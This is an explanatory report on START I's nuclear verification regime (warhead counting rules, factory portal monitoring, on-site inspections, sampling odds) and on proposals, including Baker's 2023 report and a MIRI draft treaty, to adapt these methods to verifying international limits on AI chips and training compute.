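# START I's verification regime as a model for AI agreements

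## What START I limited and why AI researchers study it

START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, committed the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their long-range nuclear forces and to let each other check the cuts. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Moscow on 31 July 1991. The Soviet Union broke up five months later. According to the US State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001), the treaty came into force only in December 1994, with Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's legal successors. It expired on 5 December 2009.

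START I was verified through an elaborate set of checks. *START* (1991), an outline kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists regular exchanges of data, a ban on hiding missile-test measurements, permanent monitoring posts outside missile factories, and twelve types of inspections and exhibitions. These checks interest people who work on AI policy because, if governments ever agree to limit AI development, each will want to know whether the others are complying. Several researchers have proposed adapting the checks to AI chips and data centers. However, START's negotiators designed them for objects that an inspector could count, while an AI agreement would have to limit what a general-purpose chip computes.

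### The limits and the counting rules

START I allowed each side 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles (long-range missiles with their launchers, and heavy bombers) and 6,000 warheads, according to the treaty text in the US State Department's *START Treaty*. Of those warheads, no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles, 1,100 on mobile land-based missiles and 1,540 on "heavy" missiles, of which each side could have 154. The treaty also capped each side's total throw-weight, the combined payload its missiles could carry, at 3,600 metric tons. Each side had to cut to 2,100 delivery vehicles and 9,150 warheads after three years, 1,900 and 7,950 after five, and the final limits after seven.

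To apply the 6,000-warhead limit, the parties counted delivery vehicles, which are large and hard to hide, rather than individual warheads. They then multiplied by the number of warheads attributed to each vehicle. An agreed database set this number for each existing type of missile, and it applied to every deployed missile of that type, however many warheads the missile actually carried. A party could not lower its count by emptying a launcher, because the rules treated every deployed launcher as if it held a missile.

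The Soviet SS-18, for example, was a heavy missile listed at ten warheads. A force of 154 used up 154 of the 1,600 delivery vehicles and 154 × 10 = 1,540 of the 6,000 warheads, which is exactly the sublimit. According to PNND's *START I Treaty*, a short summary of the terms, the Soviets agreed in a side letter to get down to that number by eliminating 22 SS-18 launchers a year for seven years. An SS-18 carrying six warheads still counted as ten, but one carrying eleven would have been a violation, and inspectors could have found it by looking at that one missile.

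For a new type of missile, the parties based the warhead count on flight tests. Each warhead travels back through the atmosphere in its own re-entry vehicle. The parties took the largest number of these vehicles that the missile had released in a single test and added any releases it had only simulated. Each side therefore needed the other's test data to know how many warheads to count.

The counting rules were more lenient for bombers. The first 150 American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, and the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight each. Any additional aircraft counted at the full load for which it was equipped. If each American bomber of this kind had room for 20 missiles, 150 of them could carry 3,000 but add only 1,500 warheads to the total. A bomber with only other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead, however many it carried.

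The count was therefore wrong, and both governments knew it. *Nuclear Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service paper on a later treaty, estimates that the United States could deploy around 7,100 warheads under its 6,000 limit. The count also left out an even larger number of warheads held in reserve. Neither side had to destroy the warheads it took off its missiles, and Bleek, in *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions*, gives estimates from 2001 of more than 5,000 warheads in the American reserve and more than 13,000 in the Russian one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022) attributes the counting rules to the technical difficulty of verification. Because neither party could check an exact number, they settled for a rough one that both could check.

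### What it means to verify a treaty

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) defines verification as the process one country uses to assess whether another is complying with an arms control agreement. Most of the raw information comes from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. The state uses them to observe the other side's forces from outside that side's territory, and would operate them with or without a treaty. Analysts then turn the data into a picture of those forces, and political leaders decide whether it shows a violation. This decision requires judgment because the data nearly always leave some doubt.

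No treaty is perfectly verifiable, so in the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. A violation was militarily significant if it might undermine a party's security. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and asked for "effective verification", which also meant detecting smaller violations that called for a political response. The Congressional Research Service found that the two standards were much the same in practice when officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate. Both depend on how large a violation is and how long it takes. A few hidden missiles mattered little beside thousands of declared warheads, and a force large enough to matter would take time to build and leave more evidence.

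START's verification tools made up for each other's limits. Satellites could survey a whole country but could not see under a missile's nose cone. Inspectors could, but only at a few places a year. Declarations gave both something to check against. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the detail in these declarations made lies easier to catch. If Russia had reported only a national total, the United States would have needed to know about many sites to expose a false one. Because Russia reported its missiles base by base, a wrong count at one base was enough. A cheater had to keep its declarations consistent for years with what satellites could see and what inspectors might find in any building they picked. Finding an undeclared base was a different problem, for which the parties relied mainly on satellites and, presumably, spies.

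### Fifteen years of compliance

Both sides met the final ceilings on 5 December 2001. The State Department's fact sheet gives these figures, some of those for 2001 being projections, since the formal exchange of data was due the following month:

| | Ceiling | US, 1994 | US, 2001 | Former USSR, 1994 | Former USSR, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed delivery vehicles | 1,600 | 1,838 | 1,238 | 1,956 | 1,140 |
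| Attributed warheads | 6,000 | 8,824 | 5,949 | 9,568 | 5,520 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 | 6,793 | 4,812 | 8,638 | 4,900 |
| Throw-weight (metric tons) | 3,600 | 2,176.5 | 1,732.5 | 5,930.4 | 3,320 |

*Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that the American compliance report of 2010 found Russia had stayed within the central limits for the treaty's whole term. Both sides raised disputes. In 2001, for instance, Russia questioned whether the United States had destroyed enough stages of one type of missile. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible for verification, testified that most of the American complaints came from different readings of the inspection rules, and called the ones still open at the end minor (Arms Control Association, 2010). Outsiders have to take this partly on trust, because the two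 governments agreed to keep the unresolved disputes confidential. The Washington Times (2010) pointed out that the 2005 report described an inability to determine whether Russia had exceeded warhead limits. That may not contradict the overall finding, since the central limits used attributed warheads rather than the number actually loaded on a particular missile, but it does show that the regime was weakest at verifying those actual loads.

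Baker notes that neither party to START I is widely thought to have tried the most serious violation, keeping forces far above the limits, and calls the system "untested" in that sense. The checks may have deterred cheating, but Russia also had little reason to cheat, because for most of START's life the Cold War was over and Russia's forces were shrinking anyway. The closest thing to a test came under the INF Treaty, a 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles with a similar verification system. The United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile about five years after the work had begun. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of them, and Baker tentatively judges American monitoring to have been adequate. One violation, caught slowly but before it mattered much, is weak evidence about what would happen in a determined attempt at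 breakout, a rapid move beyond a treaty's limits with stored or hidden items.

New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, reduced the many types of inspection to two and dropped the factory monitoring posts. Inspectors counted the warheads actually on a missile instead of using START's more complicated attribution rules. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to stay within the old limits for six months, with no verification or agreed definitions. Lewis remarks that without definitions, each country can decide for itself what counts as a deployed weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), there were still no negotiations as of December 2026, and a meeting of the American, Russian and Chinese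 presidents in Shenzhen on 19 November had produced only a promise of dialogue.

### Why proposals for AI start with compute

An AI chip is a high-end processor that developers use in large numbers to train and run advanced AI models. The chips sit in data centers, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. A training run uses thousands of chips together, often for weeks or months, to adjust the numbers inside a model (its weights) until it performs well. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, usually counted in arithmetic operations.

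Progress in AI also depends on algorithms and data, but Baker argues that both are harder to track than chips. An algorithm can travel in somebody's head, while chips are physical, the supply chain for the best ones is highly concentrated, and the largest training runs need a great many of them. To adapt one of Baker's examples, a treaty might require an independent safety auditor to approve any training run above a certain amount of compute. The amount of compute is a stand-in for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a rule would ideally depend on whether a model is safe, but the science of AI safety is too immature to write such a rule, so the paper uses thresholds on training compute. Any threshold would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute.

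Many writers compare compute to uranium, the input that nuclear inspectors track. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports two limits of this comparison that Sastry and colleagues raised in 2024. Chips emit no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to detect. And once someone releases a trained model's weights, others can use the model without repeating the training, which weakens any control that works through hardware. Comparing chips to missiles raises a different problem, because a deployed SS-18 was always a nuclear weapon system, while the same rack of chips can switch between permitted and forbidden work without looking any different from outside.

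### Two nuclear models that AI writers mix

In September 2026, two nuclear weapons specialists offered a friendly criticism of AI writers for borrowing from two separate verification traditions as if they were one. Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, call the first "intra-state" verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's civilian nuclear program is civilian and tries to detect in good time any diversion of material that could go into a bomb. In "inter-state" verification, which includes arms control treaties such as START, rival governments agree on limits and then judge whether each other's behavior fits them. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast *We Need AI Treaties*, for example, conflates counting warheads, which is arms control, with telling a weapon from a power plant, which is the IAEA's job.

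The difference matters for AI because an agreement between, say, the United States and China would need to draw on both START and the IAEA's system. Like START, it would involve two wary rivals exposing valuable secrets to each other. But chips, like the uranium the IAEA monitors, have many legitimate uses, whereas START's inspectors never had to ask whether a missile was being used peacefully. Panda and McKeon caution anyone hoping for a technical fix that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political.

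### Baker's argument

Baker's April 2023 report made the first detailed case for using nuclear verification as a model for AI. Baker did most of the research for it as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team. The report covers only rules on training that needs very large numbers of specialized chips, and only one way to check compliance, through mechanisms that would be built into the chips, such as a tamper-evident log of a chip's activity.

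From the records of nuclear negotiations, Baker identified the objections governments had raised to verification that are likely to recur with AI: secrecy and security, direct cost, and the lack of legal authority or precedent. For each objection, Baker looks for a nuclear verification system that won acceptance and worked despite facing the same difficulty or a worse one, and calls the challenge "manageable" if there is one.

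On secrecy, the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, which is arguably more sensitive than the address of a data center. They also let foreign inspectors stand beside opened missiles, with a soft cover over the re-entry vehicles so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. On cost, Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centers would cost about as much as the IAEA's inspections, or less. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022. The estimate excludes the cost of building the mechanisms into chips and running them, which Baker hopes research can reduce. On precedent, the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The Soviets rejected inspections in the early 1970s for fear of espionage, then accepted them for intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and for the long-range missiles that mattered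 most in 1991.

The conclusion holds only if two conditions are met, which Baker calls "tall orders". First, someone has to develop ways of checking chips that protect private data, create no new security holes and come at an acceptable price. Second, governments have to set up an early, incomplete verification system with enough legal flexibility to extend it when the political will appears. The IAEA's worst failure shows why that flexibility is needed. Its original agreements covered only the facilities that states declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb through a secret program in buildings next door to declared ones. The IAEA responded with a new protocol, but each state had to adopt it separately, and decades later many had not.

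Verification would depend most on privacy-preserving checks on chips, the area where nuclear history offers the least guidance. Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control never had to catch a violation by examining software, hardware or a model, and that it offers no obvious analogue. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct without showing the data. START cannot settle the engineering question of whether such methods can work at the scale of a large training run, at a price developers would accept. The test of manageability is also lenient, because it considers each challenge separately and may compare each with a different nuclear system, such as START for secrecy and the IAEA for cost, although an AI agreement would face all the challenges at once.

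*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) builds on the arms control literature, including Baker's work, to set out six layers of verification for large-scale AI development and deployment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* surveys the available tools for checking limits on training compute. Other researchers have drafted the text of an international agreement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) try to measure how intensive verification was under different arms control treaties and to draw lessons for AI governance.

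When Baker wrote, AI security was a fairly low priority for governments, and Baker expected them to be less willing to pay for verification than they had been with nuclear weapons. But on 28 July 2026, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

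## Declaring and tracking missiles, and doing the same for AI chips

START I's record-keeping was most demanding for mobile missiles. Satellites can count fixed silos, but a crew can drive a mobile missile into a forest or a shed. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began to deploy two mobile types: the SS-25, which carried one warhead and traveled by road, and the SS-24, which carried ten and traveled by rail. According to the Congressional Research Service, some American analysts doubted that the United States could count these missiles well enough to verify any limit, and feared that the Soviet Union would stockpile hidden ones. The negotiators responded by requiring each side to account for its mobile missiles from production to elimination.

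### One missile, from factory to destruction

American monitors stationed at the exit of the SS-25 assembly plant in Votkinsk, Russia, counted each missile as it left and recorded the unique identifier inscribed on it, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that staffed the post. The parties then listed the missile in a shared database, which they updated every six months, and notified each other of changes in between.

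The US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* lists the types of notification and numbers them up to 153. Type 20 gave the identifiers of mobile missiles, and type 26 reported that a missile not yet deployed had completed a journey. The two governments kept most of this information between themselves. Neither could publish the identifiers or the coordinates of a site, and either could disclose a deployed missile's relocation only after three months, and only if the government that sent the notification did not object.

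At its base, Russia had to keep the SS-25 in a "restricted area" of at most five square kilometers, with no more than ten launchers and only one type of missile. Up to seven times a year, the United States could ask Russia to display missile launchers or bombers in the open at bases of its choice, so that it could count them by satellite. If an SS-25 moved to another base, Russia had to give notice at least 24 hours before it left and confirm its arrival within 48 hours. Russia did not have to give advance notice of an exercise, but it had to report the exercise within 18 hours of the start and again within eight hours of the end. American inspectors could then check whether the missiles that came back were the ones that belonged there.

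When Russia retired the missile, it had to follow an agreed procedure to destroy it, with inspectors present for the final stages. Russia cut the last 0.78 meters off the launcher's frame, which made the launcher hard to restore and any restoration easier to spot.

These rules made it risky to keep an undeclared missile among declared ones, because an inspector might read its identifier and find no matching entry. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that the rules would not have stopped a determined effort to build and hide some extra missiles.

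START's limit of 6,000 warheads covered only those attributed to deployed weapons, so stored missiles needed a separate limit. Each side could store up to 250 mobile missiles and 110 mobile launchers, including at most 125 rail missiles and 18 rail launchers. If the Soviet Union had suddenly put all its stored launchers into service, with 18 ten-warhead SS-24s and 92 single-warhead SS-25s, it would have added 272 warheads, less than 5 percent of the 6,000. The other 140 missiles could only have reloaded launchers that had already fired. Breakout was still possible, but the United States could work out beforehand how big it might be, provided that it knew about all the missiles.

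### The post at the factory gate

Before START, the United States estimated Soviet missile production mostly from satellites, which could not observe a plant continuously. At a busy plant, it could not always tell whether a vehicle was carrying a missile. Portal monitoring under START replaced these estimates with a count. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists fairly ordinary equipment, including infrared sensors, gates, traffic lights, measuring rods and tape measures for the exit, and sensors to detect breaches of the fence. The American team at Votkinsk had no more than 30 people.

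START took the method from the INF Treaty, under which American monitors had already worked at Votkinsk. An account of those inspections kept by the Federation of American Scientists describes a large X-ray machine for telling banned SS-20s from permitted SS-25s. The machine became the subject of a serious dispute. The treaty also allowed scales for weighing trucks and railcars, but the United States chose not to install them.

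The United States never deployed a mobile long-range missile, so it had no equivalent of Votkinsk to offer. To get the Soviet Union to accept permanent monitors there, it declared its Peacekeeper a mobile missile, since it had once considered basing it that way, and let Soviet inspectors monitor the plant in Promontory, Utah, that made the first stage. In effect, it gained access to Votkinsk by opening a plant that the Soviet Union had much less need to watch. Russia's right to monitor Promontory ended in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making the Peacekeeper. The United States had done something similar under the INF Treaty with a factory in Magna, Utah. The Magna factory was a working plant with 400 to 500 vehicles coming and going each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and Soviet inspectors patrolled its two-mile fence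 on foot.

American monitors left Votkinsk in December 2009, while Russia was still building missiles there, and New START did not bring them back. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) reports that the Bush administration had agreed to end the monitoring and that Russia later rebuffed American attempts to restore it. The organization thought the new treaty could be verified without on-site monitoring at the plant. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left, so that satellites could observe it, and every missile now had a unique identifier that inspectors could check at its base. The Congressional Research Service adds that the loss was less worrying because the United States had been counting Russia's missiles for 15 years and Russia was adding only six or seven a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. Both governments also wanted a cheaper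 and simpler regime.

The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) treated the change as a serious loss. It argued that a cheater would not send accurate notices about missiles it meant to hide, whereas monitors at the gate got an exact count. It cited an American finding that Russia had moved some new launchers to an undeclared area more than 60 miles from their factory without reporting that they had left. This is a good reason to distrust exit notices, but a weaker reason to keep the post at Votkinsk, which was operating at the time and counted missiles rather than launchers. Other critics pointed out that if Russia supplied the list of identifiers, the United States could not be sure that each one was unique. Under START, the monitors had recorded the identifiers themselves.

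The defenders had the better argument about Russia in 2010, but mainly because START's monitors had already been counting missiles for 15 years. An AI agreement would begin without such a record, and with factories producing chips in large numbers. That would be closer to the situation in 1991, when monitoring at the factory gate mattered most.

### Baker's scheme for AI chips

Baker sketched a similar set of accounts for chips in an appendix to the 2023 report. The sketch was meant to show that methods already used in nuclear verification could do most of what is needed to track chips, and Baker says explicitly that it is not a policy suggestion.

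The scheme begins with a registry, the counterpart of START's database. Each state would tell an international organization about the cutting-edge AI chips on its territory and the machines that make them. Each chip's entry would give its location, specifications and unique identifier.

Location rules could restrict chips good enough for a data center to chip factories, data centers, storage sites and destruction sites, with a limited time allowed for transit between them. START used bases and restricted areas in the same way. Under such a rule, an inspector who finds a stash anywhere else can identify it as a violation without knowing the national total.

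Chip factories would have portal monitoring like Votkinsk's. Baker would add sensors on the chip-making machines to measure output, and checks on whether the factory buys more material than its declared production needs. These additions would matter more for chips than for missiles, because monitors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile, while a valuable load of AI chips fits in a car.

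At data centers, inspectors would pick a random sample of identifiers from the registry and ask the operator to produce those chips, much as START's inspectors read the identifiers on missiles. An operator with missing chips might say they had just been shipped out. To prevent this excuse, Baker suggests requiring chips to stay at a site for a minimum time after they arrive.

AI chips might eventually report their own locations. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt to the development of superintelligence, describes how this would work. A chip answers signals from several servers, and the delay in each reply shows roughly how far the chip is from that server. But a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key that a current chip uses to identify itself, then use the key to answer from somewhere else. For now, people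 would have to check the chips' locations in person.

Finally, inspectors and cameras would watch the destruction of old chips, as START's inspectors watched the destruction of missiles. Baker adds that retired chips could instead be kept in supervised storage until they are obsolete, an option START did not have.

Baker tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable, with at least five layers of defense against a large secret stock. But many of those measures catch chips that leave the system after it starts. Chips already outside it at the start would have to be found in other ways, such as through satellite images, purchases of data-center equipment, informants or inspections of suspect sites.

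### A draft treaty that gathers the chips together

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, contains draft treaty terms for chip accounting. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. To enforce the ban, each country would move its AI chips into declared facilities that the other parties could monitor. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

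The rule applies to any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The drafters chose the number by working backward from the training limit. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, compared with less than 12 days for a thousand H100s. An illegal run on an unmonitored cluster of 16 would therefore be impractical.

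| | START I, mobile missiles | Draft agreement, AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest thing covered | One missile | A cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Updates to the register | Every six months, with notifications in between | At least every 90 days |
| Notice of a move | 24 hours before departure and 48 hours after arrival | 14 days before, and the move needs approval |
| Removal from the count | Agreed destruction procedure, with inspectors | Supervised destruction with a certificate; broken chips count until then |
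| Limit on reserves | 250 missiles and 110 launchers in storage | Optional cap on yearly chip production |

The draft cites START's confidential exchange of coordinates and site diagrams as a precedent for declaring sites. It also cites START's ban on keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites as a precedent for housing AI chips apart from other computers. Many data centers mix the two, and Scher and colleagues concede that the difficulty of separating them may outweigh the benefit. They cite the INF Treaty as their precedent for monitoring at factories.

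START's negotiators worried about breakout from missiles in storage, because deployed missiles already counted in full. With AI chips, the greater breakout risk comes from those already declared and installed. By the drafters' figures, a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. A cap on spare chips would do little to prevent this, so the draft relies on checking what the installed chips compute. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying chips and closing factories would give other countries far more time to react, but they chose to leave the chips running because of the benefits of existing AI.

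### Thousands of missiles, millions of chips

A single large AI data center can hold more than 60 times as many chips as the 1,600 delivery vehicles START allowed each side. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers alone have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. At this scale, even a small percentage error matters. One percent of START's limit was 16 delivery vehicles, while 1 percent of the chips at a 100,000-chip site is 1,000. If those were H100s, a thief could use them to complete a banned training run in under two weeks.

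Despite the large totals, two things make the task easier. The first is that the supply chain is concentrated. According to Scher and colleagues, as of 2025 the Taiwanese company TSMC made around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three of its plants could make most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines those plants need, and two or three firms make most of the special memory that AI chips use. The second is that inspectors could recognize today's AI chips by their large memory and specialized circuits, even though the same production lines also make chips for phones.

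Most AI chips also sit in relatively few places. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and power supply, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. The drafters are unsure whether agencies could find a site with 1,000, and they expect real difficulty below 100. The draft seems inconsistent about how long the search would take. Its main text gives countries 120 days to find and gather every cluster above the limit, but an appendix says the search for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents could take up to two years.

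The concentration of chip factories creates a political problem. START's monitored plants were on the parties' own territory, but the most important chip plants are in Taiwan, which could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. The drafters suggest an arrangement like the one between the IAEA, Taiwan and the United States, under which the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Monitors in Taiwan would not see chips from China's own emerging supply chain, so the United States would also want monitors at the gates of Chinese factories. If START is any guide, China would then ask for access to American plants, even if it had little to learn there.

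Ownership is another complication. The Soviet state owned its missiles and could order them to a base, whereas AI chips belong mostly to companies, along with some universities and individuals. A government would need legal powers to make these owners register or move their chips. The drafters suggest that the US government might have to take chips by eminent domain and compensate their owners.

A chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it, because companies rent out computing power over the internet. The draft gives the example of a firm in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. It would hold all three governments responsible for stopping banned research and would allow outsiders to rent monitored chips. That should work if the checks on what the chips compute are good enough.

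### The chips that already exist

START faced a version of the hardest problem, because the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before the treaty took effect. Portal monitoring could count only missiles that left the factory afterward. The parties recorded the identifiers of the missiles the Soviet Union declared. For any others, the United States relied on satellites and on the chance that inspectors would notice an undeclared missile among the declared ones. By 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service, the United States was much less concerned, because any missile hidden before START would be getting old and had probably not been properly maintained.

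For chips, investigators would start by comparing the previous few years of sales records from chip makers, server makers and distributors with what owners declared. Scher and colleagues think this would catch even the majority of secret government projects, since their chips probably passed through ordinary suppliers at some point. Records are weakest for chips that smugglers or informal dealers have resold. A register of new chips would not solve this problem. Fast production would soon make the old chips a small share of the total, but the drafters argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share.

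Time may also help less than it did with missiles. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock would wear out, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, 1,000 hidden H100s could do what 27,000 do today. This is why the draft would also ban research into more efficient training, a restriction that is much harder to verify than a count of chips. A hidden cluster can also train a model where it is, as long as it has electricity and cooling. To use its extra missiles, the Soviet Union would have had to bring them into a working force, with launchers and crews, where START's inspectors and American satellites had a chance of seeing them.

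## On-site inspections at missile bases and data centers

START I let each side send inspectors to check the other's declarations. The Congressional Research Service lists twelve types of visit, three of which were exhibitions, where the host displayed weapons for the visitors to examine.

| Purpose | Type of visit | What inspectors confirmed | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| First declarations | Baseline data | Each site held what the first declaration listed | Once per site, in the treaty's first months |
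| | New facility | The same, for sites declared later | Once, within 60 days of notice |
| Updates | Data update | Current numbers and types at a site | 15 a year, shared with suspect-site visits |
| | Suspect site | No secret assembly of mobile missiles | Counted toward the 15 |
| | Post-exercise | No extra mobile missiles had joined a base | After an exercise |
| Re-entry vehicles | Re-entry vehicle | One missile carried no more than its attributed number | 10 a year |
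| Removals | Conversion or elimination | The owner had really converted or destroyed a weapon | As needed |
| | Close-out | A site had really closed | Within 60 days of notice |
| | Formerly declared facility | A closed site had stayed closed | 3 a year |
| Technical features | Technical characteristics | Missiles and launchers matched their declared features | By type, early on and for new types |
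| | Distinguishability | Bombers with different roles looked different | By type, early on |
| | Bomber baseline | Non-nuclear, training and former bombers met the conversion rules | During the baseline period |

The three yearly quotas add up to 28 visits at short notice, and Russia had about 60 facilities open to inspection.

The United States got its figures from satellites and Russia's own declarations, and sent inspectors to check some of those figures. Ten re-entry vehicle inspections a year could not show how many warheads Russia had deployed, but they made it risky for Russia to load extra ones. Inspectors also learned things about the other side's weapons and routines that had little to do with the treaty's limits, and the Congressional Research Service credits this regular contact with easing suspicion.

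### Inspecting one missile

Before American inspectors could check the warheads on an SS-18, the heavy Soviet missile that counted as carrying ten, the US Department of State's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* required the United States to give at least 16 hours' notice of their landing. The notice named the inspectors, ten at most, but not the base. The team leader named the base between four and 24 hours after the scheduled landing. Within an hour of that, Russia had to freeze certain work there, and could not open a closed silo or start removing a missile or its front end. It had nine hours to get the inspectors to the base.

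At the base, the Russian escorts handed over a diagram of the silos and the team leader picked one. If the escorts said it was empty, the leader could pick another, and could also send up to four inspectors to confirm that the first was empty.

The next steps, in the US Department of State's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections*, had to let inspectors count re-entry vehicles without learning how they were built. Inspectors stood where they could see the rim of the silo, normally within 50 meters, and watched from the moment the lid opened. They could check that no vehicle or container leaving the area held a re-entry vehicle. Russian technicians could take the missile's front end to a separate room and remove its shroud out of sight, but the inspectors first searched the room and then watched or sealed its exits. The technicians could also cover the re-entry vehicles. The inspectors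 then had up to 15 minutes to look at the front end from within five meters. They could not take photographs themselves, but if something looked doubtful, they could ask an escort to take two instant pictures, one for each party.

The inspection established only that one SS-18 held no more than ten re-entry vehicles. The missile might have held six, because START I allowed covers that hid the exact number. If Russia said an object on the front end was not a re-entry vehicle, it had to prove this to the inspectors' satisfaction. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, so it required a separate cover for each re-entry vehicle.

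Reentry vehicle inspections did not always go smoothly. The US government's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007), made in the treaty's joint compliance commission, records that Russia conducted a demonstration to confirm that the SS-25 carried no more than its attributed number of reentry vehicles. Presumably inspectors' usual view of the missile's covered front end had left some doubt.

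### Looking at chips without seeing the model

Inspectors could carry out Baker's random checks of chip identifiers at short notice and with a freeze on removals, as under START. The number printed on a chip does not reveal the model's weights or the customers' data, which are in memory and storage. The operator could shut down a server and clear its memory before opening it, and the inspectors would not have to connect their own devices.

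START also offers a useful rule for inspecting covered objects. Under the US Department of State's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects*, the host had to satisfy inspectors that a covered object was what the host said it was, but could choose how. For example, it could lift part of the cover or let inspectors measure the object to confirm it was too small to be a missile. A company with secret equipment in its data center would probably want the same choice.

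However, the size test that kept START's inspectors out of most rooms and boxes would be of little use with objects as small as chips. Inspectors looking for undeclared chips would have to open far more containers and would see more of what the company wants to hide. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that this kind of problem gets worse as AI improves, because better analysis helps inspectors detect violations but also helps them infer secrets from whatever else they see. Inspectors can easily check a chip's identifier without seeing the model's weights, but the identifier shows only where the chip is. It is much harder to check what the chip has computed without exposing the model.

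### How much a small sample can show

Ten missiles a year sounds like very few. Suppose that 5 percent of a country's missiles carried too many warheads and that inspectors picked missiles at random. Each pick would have a 95 percent chance of landing on a legal missile. The chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in ten picks would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40 percent.

If the cheating continued for five years, 50 picks would raise the chance of detection to about 92 percent. The real odds could have been better, because inspectors could use intelligence to choose sites. The odds could also have been worse if a cheater put all its overloaded missiles at one base, because START allowed only two of these inspections a year at each base.

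Statistics cannot settle whether a 40 percent chance is enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have provided some assurance, because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they would also have given the visitors a chance to spy. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could live with, not technical calculations. The two sides had other differences too, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections. Panda and McKeon observe that governments find it harder to set aside worst cases when a technology's possible consequences are greater. If so, the two sides of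 an AI agreement might disagree even more about how many inspections are enough.

The number of chips inspectors need to check depends little on how many a large data center holds. If 1 percent of the registered chips are missing, inspectors need a random sample of 299 for a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. The required sample is close to 299 whether the site has 100,000 chips or 10 million, though about 258 would be enough at a site with 1,000. START gave most inspection teams 24 hours at a site, and checking 299 chips in that time would mean checking 12 or 13 an hour.

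This result holds for a fixed *share* of missing chips. A cheater may instead need a fixed *number*, and would then benefit from a larger total. A thousand chips are 1 percent of 100,000 but 0.1 percent of a million, so inspectors at the larger site would have to check about 3,000. To have the same chance of detecting that 16 chips were missing from a site with 100,000, they would have to check about 17,000. But 16 H100s, the threshold in the draft superintelligence agreement, are too few for a practical training run. Inspectors would worry more about a thousand missing chips, which a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand could reveal. Sampling would also work only if it were hard to put a copied identifier on a cheaper chip.

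Large numbers of chips do not by themselves prevent inspectors from checking declared sites, because inspectors can check a sample drawn from a register. However, that sample cannot include unregistered chips.

### Sites that nobody declared

Suspect-site inspections applied only to a short list of facilities, so the United States could not use them to search any building it suspected. Under the treaty's rules for adding to the list, these facilities were mainly plants that made missiles at least as large as a mobile missile but had no permanent monitors, and plants where permanent monitoring had ended. Each visit also counted against the annual quota of 15 data-update inspections.

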